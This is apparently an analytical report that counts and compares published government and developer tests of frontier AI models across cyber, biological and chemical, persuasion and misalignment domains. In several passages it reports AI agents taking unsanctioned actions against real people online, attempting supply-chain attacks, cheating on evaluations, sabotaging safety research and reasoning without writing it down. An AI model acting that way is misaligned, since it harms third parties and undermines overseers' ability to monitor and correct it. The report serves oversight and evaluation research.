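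UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, after getting stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Both ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders.

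The post is short, but it covers a large amount of testing. Each attempt at The Last Ones, the British test, had a budget of 100 million tokens, so the ten attempts could have used a billion. The RNA design benchmark in Anthropic's card for the same model allowed eight attempts of a million tokens each. Each test counts as one evaluation, although the British test's total token budget was 125 times as large.

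OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the simulations (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). UK AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Across these three publications in about a month, UK AISI tested more models but reused the same ranges for much of the work.

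Rapid progress is probably one reason for the repetition. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In July, it found that the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

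UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of evaluations. It is useful for tracking abilities over time, but adding it to the table would count many tests twice.

Some cyber tests have also produced evidence of misalignment. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A more serious case followed within days, when the institute was testing agents in what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. The technical paper, quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, covers 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. If each instance came from a different attempt, 16% of attempts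 involved unsanctioned action.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain (outside code that other programs depend on) and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. The agents' attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm. The agents' conduct counts under misalignment, as do the two later publications on it. One examines why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and the other reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

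The Astra result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own finding that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be right, since a model can improve on average while getting worse at one kind of behaviour. But anyone who read only OpenAI's card would have missed the exception, which UK AISI published 25 days after the model's release.

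### British work on biology, safeguards and misalignment

UK AISI has published no standalone biological or chemical results for a named model since o1, but it continues to publish related research. In October 2026, it published one study of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. Another tested whether leaving hazardous data out of training makes open-weight protein models safer. It did, though fine-tuning could undo the effect. Both studies belong in the biological domain, the first as a capability evaluation and the second as a safeguard test, but neither tested a particular frontier model before release.

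Much of the safeguard work is done with developers. In September 2025, UK AISI described continuing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. By July 2026, its staff were also attacking the internal systems that frontier companies use to monitor their AI agents. Those exercises count as safeguard tests under misalignment.

Direct tests of misalignment came later than the cyber tests. The first post on named models, from November 2025, covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. An April 2026 update examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

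### The American assessments of Chinese models

All six of CAISI's publications on named models since June 2025 are about Chinese open-weight models. The first compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), CAISI found DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task. DeepSeek's models also gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions.

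Neither finding belongs in the six domains. The first is about prompt injection. The second comes from a censorship test, which checks the model's output for a government's talking points. These could mislead people, but the test doesn't measure whether they change anyone's mind, so it isn't a persuasion test.

Much of CAISI's later work also falls outside the domains, as this breakdown of four assessments shows.

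| Model | Capability benchmarks | Cyber benchmarks among them | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 | 2 | Censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 1 | Cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 9 | 2 | Agent hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 2 | Cyber safeguards |

The remaining benchmarks cover mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning. Some of the science questions are about biology or chemistry, but they test general knowledge rather than a model's ability to help with weapons. Software engineering is harder to classify because long coding tasks have been used elsewhere to test autonomy. Counting it as an autonomy test would raise the number of publications covering autonomy from two to six. This count leaves these benchmarks out because CAISI presents them as measures of general ability.

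CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 40% on Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall. In that evaluation, CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, so cyber made up a fifth of the overall score although only one of the nine benchmarks covered it. CAISI ran only part of that benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest of the score statistically.

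CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the easiest to count by page. It has four pages on cyber, two covering capabilities and two covering safeguards, and one page on biology safeguards. Another page summarises the safeguard results for both domains. The cyber safeguard results depend heavily on how a request is framed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required building a working exploit.

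The UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a week after its launch and shortly before Moonshot planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished it once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier assessment had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so scores from different government reports may not be directly comparable.

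The institutes ran a limited set of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so the assessment's narrow scope does not show that CAISI had lost interest in other risks. CAISI's next assessment, of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was also about cyber. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, dates that assessment to 17 September and says CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

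American models appear in these reports only for comparison, but the comparisons show how much access CAISI has to them. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public, and ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. Counting CAISI's publications by title therefore understates how much it has tested American models.

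### Voluntary access

This access depends on the developers' consent. US AISI signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and its mandate still includes voluntary agreements. UK AISI extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and in May 2026 announced one with Microsoft covering high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

Developers can also refuse government testing. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, which caused concern within the British government, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A count should record zero British pre-release tests of this model in every domain, because the reason for the gap is known. Governments don't need a developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on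 its own servers.

### Government tests inside developers' cards

Developers' cards are the second source for government testing, and some results appear nowhere else.

| Card | Government testers | Domains | What the card gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, Dec 2024 | UK and US | Not named | A mention |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | UK and US | CBRN, cyber, autonomy | Subjects only |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | Not named | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | A general description |
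| Claude Mythos 5, Jun 2026 | UK | Cyber, misalignment | Results, including five pages on alignment and monitorability |
| GPT-5.6, Jul 2026 | UK | Misalignment | Results |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | UK | Misalignment | Results on alignment and monitorability |

Anthropic's card reports a government finding that Mythos 5 compromised safety research tasks about seven times as often as earlier models. This is one of the most worrying government results on misalignment, but the ratio isn't meaningful without a starting rate. A rise from 1% to 7% would call for a very different response than a rise from 10% to 70%, though both are sevenfold.

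UK AISI tested how much Astra could work out without writing down its reasoning. Transformer, a publication on AI, reports that, working this way, the model could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. That was roughly ten times the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol. Like other monitorability tests of what a model can do, this one belongs under misalignment with a "capability" label.

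Including the cards narrows the gap between cyber and misalignment in 2026. In the institutes' own publications that year, cyber appears eight times and misalignment twice. Adding the cards for Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra raises those counts to nine and five. The Mythos Preview card adds nothing to either, because it does not show which organisation tested what.

### New names and mandates

The British institute kept all of its testing domains when it changed its name. A week after the change, UK AISI still listed cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards, the same areas as in its May 2024 tests. The list may have been out of date, but the institute's later work also suggests that it had not narrowed its scope. In spring 2025, it published RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomous replication, and in December it published a large study of AI persuasion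 in *Science*.

The new name coincided with more work on crimes outside the six domains, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Misalignment tests of named models first appeared nine months after the change. Anthropic's alignment chapters were growing over the same period, so the new name is unlikely to explain these tests.

The American case is less clear. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* summarises CAISI's June 2025 mandate as identifying threats to national security "in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons" and evaluating foreign AI. The passage mentions neither autonomy nor misalignment. Both joint reports from 2024 described tests of AI development and biological capabilities, but none of the six later publications presents a test of either capability as a risk test.

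But CAISI also went from publishing pre-release tests of American models to publishing tests of Chinese models that were already public. The change in domains could come from the mandate, the choice of models or decisions about what to publish. A fair comparison would need to include the domains covered by a CAISI test of an American model after June 2025.

The mandate also doesn't reliably indicate what CAISI publishes. It includes chemical weapons, and Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists a chemical and biological team among the centre's six technical teams in April 2026. None of the six publications has a chemical test, and only the page on GLM-5.2's safeguards has a biological one.

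The centre's third name has so far changed only how it is described. In September 2026, President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported, and federal agencies began changing their terms. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons in the centre's mandate. The centre has since published draft guidance on measuring uplift, but its latest model assessment, of GLM-5.3, predates the change.

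### How the governments' balance differs from the developers'

In the three long developer reports from 2026, autonomy and misalignment together had the most pages, followed by biological and chemical risks and then cyber. Of the 15 government entries for 2026, including the cards, nine are on cyber, five on misalignment and one on biology. Publications are a much cruder unit than pages, so only the order of the domains is worth comparing.

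Part of the difference is probably due to what governments can safely publish. Cyber results can help organisations defend themselves. UK AISI's post on Mythos Preview, for example, ends with advice on security updates and access controls. Governments have the same reasons as developers to withhold biological results, so the published order is only weak evidence that they spend less effort on biology.

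Government tests add the most to the public evidence when a developer has published little. For example, Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards, so most of the public evidence on those subjects comes from the two institutes.

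## Finding chemical and persuasion tests under other headings

Chemical and persuasion tests are the easiest to miscount. Chemical tests usually share a heading with biological tests, which take up almost all of the section, so counting headings overstates the amount of chemical testing. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, and many later persuasion tests are in usage-policy chapters, appendices or sections on "harmful manipulation", where a search for "persuasion" can miss them.

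### How much of the combined sections is chemical

The CBRN section in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 has 16 pages, 13 of them on biology. Chemistry gets two sentences on page 90, which also covers radiological and nuclear risks. This counts as zero pages under the page rule because the next heading is on the same page. That is about right, since Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own.

| Model | Biological material | Chemical material |
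|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 13 pages, ten tests | Two sentences, no tests by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Aug 2025 | The only results listed under CBRN | None listed |
| Grok 4, Aug 2025 | Three tests | One test |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | 11 pages | No tests, internal or external |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | 9 pages | 1 page, one red-teaming exercise |

The entry for Opus 4.1 comes from the contents list of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, where the only results heading under "CBRN evaluations" is for biological risk.

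The Mythos Preview card has three pages on chemical and biological risks together, then one paragraph on chemistry and nine pages on biology. Anthropic had two specialists in chemical weapons synthesis, both with defence backgrounds, probe the model. It reported only that their findings "mirror those of our biology red teamers", who had found the model good at pulling together published research but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. The chemical exercise counts as one evaluation, marked as red teaming, and has no score that could be compared with a later model's.

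Anthropic still gives one verdict for chemical and biological weapons together. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, as able to help people make known weapons of both kinds but not new ones. Alongside that verdict, it describes "expanded biological safeguards".

One of the planning exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2 is harder to classify because it was about rare earths, which are metals, and could be coded as a chemical test. Mowshowitz discusses it under "Biological Threats", and nothing in the results he quotes connects it to chemical weapons. It stays in the biological column under the default rule for combined sections. Moving it would give chemistry as much as 256 hours of human time, from 16 participants with up to 16 hours each, compared with no stated hours for the two specialists who tested Mythos Preview.

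OpenAI's testing also appears to focus more on biology than chemistry. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one category, but the four exploratory and expert exercises described earlier for GPT-6.2 are all biological. Its public warnings have also emphasized biology. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI was increasing its safety testing because its next models might enable people with no scientific background to create dangerous biological agents.

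Google DeepMind reports its CBRN testing together, so the pages on chemical testing can't be counted separately. Google compared Gemini 3 Pro's results with those of earlier models on two tests, LAB-Bench and a virology test, both of which are biological. Its multiple-choice tests for the Gemini 2.5 models did include chemistry questions from WMDP, which xAI also used for Grok 4.

Chemical tests make up the largest share in some of the least demanding testing. One in four of xAI's chemical and biological tests was chemical, because a multiple-choice test is about as easy to run in chemistry as in biology. Anthropic's biology work includes trials with dozens of participants and has no chemical equivalent. A high chemical share can therefore simply reflect how little biology testing a developer did.

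### A chemical finding in a sabotage report

Evidence about chemical misuse can also appear outside the CBRN section. In Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's own work, it reported finding that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were unusually open to misuse when operating a computer through its graphical interface. SOFX quotes the passage, which mentions the models "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development".

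News headlines stated the finding more strongly. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported that the model had assisted in developing chemical weapons, but omitted the words "in small ways" from its opening summary. Someone relying on news coverage could easily record a chemical capability evaluation that Anthropic never ran. Anthropic's passage concerns whether the models went along with a harmful request, so it is evidence about safeguards in the chemical domain and provides little information about how useful the models' help would have been.

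A count by heading would include this finding under misalignment but not under chemistry. The table should list the result as a reported finding, not as a distinct evaluation, because the quoted passage doesn't give the number of trials or the success rate for chemical requests.

### Why developers test biology first

Developers have three main reasons for giving chemistry so little space. The most common is the scale of possible harm. In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic says it focuses on the biological risks "with the largest consequences, such as pandemics". A pathogen can spread from person to person, while a chemical agent harms only those exposed to it. This difference is a good reason to test biology first, especially for Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

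The reason is weaker at lower levels of harm. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack could do that without starting an epidemic, so chemical risk can be large enough to need its own tests even if biological risk is larger.

Anthropic's second reason was that others were doing the work. For Opus 4, it relied on the UK and US government institutes to analyze chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear risks. The nuclear arrangement makes sense because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The agency has worked formally with Anthropic since February 2024 and shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company.

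Chemical testing depends less on secrets. Anthropic later found two outside specialists, and xAI used a public benchmark. The two institutes have not published any chemical results for Opus 4, so readers cannot check the analysis Anthropic relied on. The arrangement also seems to have been unreliable, since four months after Opus 4, the Future of Life Institute recorded no external chemical evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

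A third reason, from OpenAI, is that biological results can serve as an indicator for the combined category. If a model crosses the biological threshold, the developer applies safeguards to the whole category, so a chemical result would not change the decision. The indicator is unreliable when a model falls short of the threshold, because a model could be weak at virology and still be good at planning a chemical synthesis.

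Anthropic, for example, released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower safety standard after concluding that it fell below a threshold for CBRN weapons in general, but every CBRN test the company described for it was biological. The two specialists' findings on Mythos Preview are some evidence that chemical and biological abilities rise together, though they are the judgement of two people about one model.

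Even where biology tests are enough to judge a model's chemical capability, they don't show whether its chemical safeguards work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked only "high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content", meaning material with no ordinary use, and relied on monitoring for the rest. Many industrial chemicals have legitimate uses, so the line between safe and dangerous requests differs from the one in virology. A filter that performs well on pathogens could still fail on nerve agents. Gray Swan's public tests of chemical weapons jailbreaks are therefore useful, although they come from outside the developers and can't replace tests of a model's knowledge.

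### Persuasion tests while OpenAI tracked the risk

Persuasion had its own rating in OpenAI's cards from 2024 until April 2025. OpenAI rated it medium in the cards for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, using quite different tests for each.

| Model | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | Effect of AI articles and chatbots on political opinions, compared with articles by professional writers | No better than the writers overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons |
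| GPT-4o, voice | Effect of AI audio clips and conversations, compared with human ones | 78% of the human effect for clips, 65% for conversations |
| o1 | Persuasiveness of replies to posts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, compared with human replies | Roughly the 80th to 90th percentile |
| GPT-4.5 | Getting another AI model to hand over money (MakeMePay) | Received a payment in 57% of conversations |
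| GPT-4.5 | Getting another AI model to say a secret word (MakeMeSay) | Succeeded in 72% of conversations |

The voice study of GPT-4o comes closest to measuring persuasion as most people understand it. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, which reduced the chance of influencing a real election. It measured how far AI clips and conversations moved their political preferences, then surveyed them again a week later, when the effects were close to zero.

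To test how persuasive o1 was, OpenAI used posts from a forum where people share an opinion and invite others to change it. The model wrote replies to the posts, and human raters judged how persuasive they were compared with replies from real users. A score at the 80th percentile means a reply from the model had about an 80% chance of being rated above a human one. The test didn't check whether the replies changed anyone's opinion.

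The two games are even less related to public opinion. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays someone with money to give away. GPT-4.5 did well partly by asking for small sums. In MakeMeSay, the model has to get its partner to say a particular word in conversation without revealing that aim. Both tests are easy to repeat, and OpenAI had also run them on o1. But a trick that works on a language model may fail on a person, and vice versa.

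Between August 2024 and February 2025, the persuasion rating of OpenAI's models stayed the same, but the main evidence for it changed from people's opinions to contests between models. The cards therefore can't show whether the models became more persuasive. Testing effort held steady or grew if measured by the number of evaluations, but probably declined if measured by human time.

### The dispute over removing persuasion

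OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework about seven weeks after releasing GPT-4.5. According to Goldman and Kahn, the company would stop assessing models for this risk before release and rely on usage rules and monitoring instead.

It argued that persuasion fell short of the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. As examples, it cited its work with C2PA, which develops standards for showing where digital media came from, and its support for laws on the subject in Florida and California.

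In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He also cited an assessment by OpenAI's o3 model, which described the argument as logically coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended restoring the category. A chatbot's output isn't much evidence, but the distinction between coherence and strategy is useful here. OpenAI applied its definition consistently, and the disagreement is about whether a definition based on deaths and financial damage leaves out something important.

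Several people who spoke to Goldman and Kahn thought it did. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be an existential danger to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, founder of TrueMedia, a nonprofit that fought AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

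Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more concerned about the timing, and warned against companies lowering a risk's priority just as their models start to approach it. Under OpenAI's earlier rules, a high persuasion rating could have blocked a launch. The published results give her concern only limited support. GPT-4.5 did better than earlier OpenAI models in the two games, but its rating was still medium, and nothing in its card suggests that OpenAI expected the next model to be rated high.

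Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, was more cautious. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it under its existing rules on model development and use. He said it was unclear how this would work in politics, where the persuasive power of AI was still contested. OpenAI later preferred to monitor manipulation after release, which fits his reading fairly well.

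An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously defended the change, saying that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and that its risk was vaguer and more ambivalent than that of help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The second point is stronger, because OpenAI had shown that it could measure some forms of persuasion, and a persuasive model can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Chemical weapons tests don't have this ambiguity, because a model's success on them is undesirable.

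*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) finds that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns sway public opinion. That uncertainty makes OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion easier to defend under the company's own criteria. It is also a reason to keep testing, because a developer that has stopped measuring persuasion will be slow to notice if its models become able to sway public opinion.

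### Refusal tests and simulated campaigns at Anthropic

Anthropic had no formal persuasion threshold in the early versions of its safety framework, but its cards covered part of the subject. In May 2025, a month after OpenAI's change, Anthropic reported how Claude Opus 4 responded to requests that plainly broke the company's usage policy, including requests related to influence operations. One sample prompt asked for social media posts falsely telling military families that a candidate planned to cut veterans' benefits.

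Across all topics, Anthropic used tens of thousands of prompts per model in several languages, and Opus 4 gave a harmless response 98.43% of the time. The published table has no separate figure for influence operations. Because these prompts test safeguards, a model that refused every harmful request could still be extremely persuasive once jailbroken.

Anthropic added a capability evaluation with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It tested whether a helpful-only version of the model could run an influence operation from start to finish on a simulated social media platform with content moderation and other users who pushed back.

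The test has two scenarios. In one, the model has to discourage voters from supporting a particular candidate by faking a grassroots movement. In the other, it looks for divisions between groups in a country and writes emotional messages to inflame them. Each scenario has 70 success criteria, and the score is the average share the model meets.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
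|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Mythos Preview met about four more criteria than Opus 4.6 in the first scenario and six more in the second. Anthropic concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction for most steps, because it could not manage networks of false identities or coordinate message delivery well enough by itself. The version released to partners scored near zero because it generally refused to start.

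The simulated campaign addresses one of the objections to persuasion testing. An influence campaign requires accounts, timing and a way past moderators as well as good arguments, and a survey about one audio clip would miss the first three. But the simulation doesn't measure whether real people change their minds, which OpenAI measured with GPT-4o. The two tests fall in the same domain but measure different abilities, so a rise in one isn't evidence of a rise in the other.

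All this takes up one page of a 245-page card, in an appendix on agentic safety. The test also appears in later cards, including one page of the Claude Opus 4.8 card in May, four pages after a separate section on election integrity, and in the Mythos 5.2 card. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. That comparison is hard to interpret because Anthropic had already said that the test appeared saturated for Mythos 5.1. If so, the test lost much of its value within about five months of its first publication.

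Anthropic also expanded the refusal tests, adding a set of longer conversations about election integrity for Opus 5. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses in them than Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations. It also scored slightly lower on election integrity, but that difference was within the margin of error. Someone who read only the page on simulated campaigns would miss the drop on influence operations.

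The political bias section of the Mythos Preview card falls outside the six domains. It checks whether the model treats opposing views alike. Bias could influence users, but the test does not measure that influence and involves no attempt at persuasion. Election-integrity tests count as persuasion safeguards when they score responses to attempts to mislead voters, but those that only check facts about voting also fall outside the six domains.

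### Tests by Google DeepMind, xAI and outsiders

Google DeepMind published persuasion tests 18 months before it added harmful manipulation to its framework. Because of the new category, its release reports began to cover the subject, with three pages for Gemini 3 Pro and 15 for Gemini 4 Argon.

One of OpenAI's own tests, MakeMeSay, also remained in use after the company's persuasion category ended. OpenAI had made the test public, and xAI reported Grok 4's results on it in August 2025. Someone counting tests by the headings in the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table would miss it and find no persuasion testing at all.

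Outside groups have done some of the work, but little of it appears in the cards. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that independent evaluators' results on influence campaigns were consistent with its own, but it did not give their scores or describe their methods. This is enough to record that outside testing took place, but not enough to count it as a distinct evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's large study of AI persuasion and the Shanghai laboratory's experiment contain far more detail, but neither tested a new model before release.

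The European Union may have helped bring persuasion testing back. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that the latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. But the final text, in July 2025, required signatories, including Google and Anthropic, to assess harmful manipulation. Google's new category followed in September, and Anthropic's simulated campaign followed in April 2026. The timing is consistent with EU influence, but Google had studied manipulation for years and may have added the category anyway.

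### Whether persuasion testing shrank

OpenAI reduced its testing for persuasion before release and has not clearly restored it. The GPT-5.6 card has no section on persuasion under another name, so OpenAI's decision changed more than the label. Monitoring for misuse can catch real campaigns that no laboratory test would reproduce, but it begins only after people have the model.

Persuasion testing returned across the industry in 2025 and 2026, mainly at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It now fills more pages than it did when OpenAI tracked the risk, since Google's 15 pages on Argon alone exceed anything from the earlier period. It is unclear whether it also takes more human time, because OpenAI's voice study had more than 3,800 participants, while Anthropic's simulated campaigns have no human targets.

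Persuasion tests are better counted under three subtotals, because a single total would hide this change in method. The subtotals would cover effects on people's beliefs, ability to run a campaign, and refusal of requests to manipulate. Opus 4 would then have an entry only under refusals, Mythos Preview under refusals and campaigns, and GPT-4o under effects on beliefs. The two games belong under a fourth subtotal, for persuading other AI models, until someone shows that success in them predicts success at persuading people.

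## Separating relabelling from real change

Between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, alignment rose from 47% to 73% of the pages Anthropic gave to CBRN, autonomy, cyber and alignment. Part of that rise is reclassification, because a whole topic moved into the alignment chapter between the two cards. To find out how large that part is, calculate each share twice:

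1. Calculate the domain's share of each card under the card's own headings. Call it H₁ for the earlier card and H₂ for the later one.
2. Sort both cards into the same fixed categories and calculate the shares again, as C₁ and C₂.
3. Subtract the second change from the first.

effect of reclassification = (H₂ − H₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

The term C₂ − C₁ is the real change in what the developer published. It can still include a change in how much the developer writes about each test, so it helps to run the calculation on tests as well as pages. The relabelling effect is positive if the headings make a domain's gain look larger than it was, and negative if they make it look smaller.

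### From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's card for Opus 4 covered reward hacking in a separate 13-page chapter, outside the four sections compared here. Its card for Mythos Preview covers reward hacking in the alignment chapter. The fixed categories in the category table place reward hacking under misalignment, so the misalignment figure for Opus 4 includes those 13 pages.

| Treatment of reward hacking | Opus 4 | Mythos Preview | Rise in percentage points |
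|---|---|---|---|
| As the headings have it | 30 of 64 pages (46.9%) | 91 of 125 (72.8%) | 25.9 |
| Counted as alignment in both cards | 43 of 77 (55.8%) | 91 of 125 (72.8%) | 17.0 |
| Left out of both cards | 30 of 64 (46.9%) | 85 of 119 (71.4%) | 24.6 |

Reclassification accounts for about 9 points (25.9 minus 17.0), or roughly a third of the apparent rise. The other two thirds reflect real change.

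The last row checks that result by leaving reward hacking out of both cards. This also holds the categories constant, but it puts the effect of reclassification at only about one point. The two estimates differ because the material on reward hacking shrank from 13 pages to 6, including a review of training data. If reward hacking counts as alignment, that cut offsets some of the growth elsewhere in the domain. The 17-point figure is the right one for misalignment as a whole and the 24.6-point figure describes the rest of the domain, but most of the rise is real on either treatment.

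Four pages in each alignment chapter arguably belong elsewhere. The four in the Opus 4 chapter cover jailbreaks and obeying harmful instructions from operators, which are closer to safeguard tests. The four in the Mythos Preview chapter cover hallucinations. Removing all eight makes little difference, leaving a rise from 53% to 72% (18 or 19 points).

Alignment gained 48 pages, while the other domains together stayed at 34. CBRN went from 16 pages to 13, autonomy from 12 to 14 and cyber from 6 to 7. Their combined share fell from 44% to 27% because alignment grew, so the drop is not evidence that Anthropic cut its testing for weapons and hacking to make room for alignment. However, page counts can't show whether staff moved from one subject to another.

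Most of the 48 extra pages come from two kinds of work. The Mythos Preview card has 32 pages on the model's internals, a subject with no section of its own in the Opus 4 card. The automated behavioural audit grew from three pages to 12.

### An OpenAI pair on either side of a new framework

For OpenAI, the most useful comparison is between two cards published just before and after the framework changed in April 2025. OpenAI (2025) published its card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, under the old framework on 31 January. OpenAI (2025) published its card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the new framework, on 16 April. Other things had little time to change in the 11 weeks between them. The table shows the number of framework tests with reported results.

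| Domain | o3-mini, tests | o3 and o4-mini, tests | o3-mini, pages | o3 and o4-mini, pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | 9 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Cyber | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Persuasion | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Radiological and nuclear (outside the six) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 11 | 22 | 16 |

In January, 5 of the 22 tests (23%) were under the heading "model autonomy". By April that heading was gone, but a new one, "AI self-improvement", covered five tests that belong in the same domain. A count by headings would therefore wrongly show autonomy falling from 23% to zero. Three of the five tests are the same as in January: OpenAI's interview questions for research engineers, SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software problems) and a test of reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own staff.

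With the categories held constant, autonomy's share rises from 23% to 45%, but reclassification makes it appear to disappear. The formula gives a reclassification effect of −23 minus 23, or about −45 points when calculated from unrounded figures.

OpenAI reported five autonomy tests and gave them six pages in both cards, so autonomy's share rose only because the total number of tests halved. At Anthropic, by contrast, one domain grew and the others stayed the same. Leaving out the radiological and nuclear tests raises OpenAI's starting share to 26% but doesn't change the conclusion.

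The content of the autonomy tests did change somewhat. OpenAI dropped data science competitions and a group of tasks about acquiring resources, which it had used to judge whether a model could replicate itself. It added freelance software jobs and a test of replicating AI research papers. These changes moved the domain towards AI research, in line with its new heading.

Reclassification explains none of the fall in persuasion's share from 18% to zero. Both methods show the same fall because OpenAI did not report the four persuasion tests under another name.

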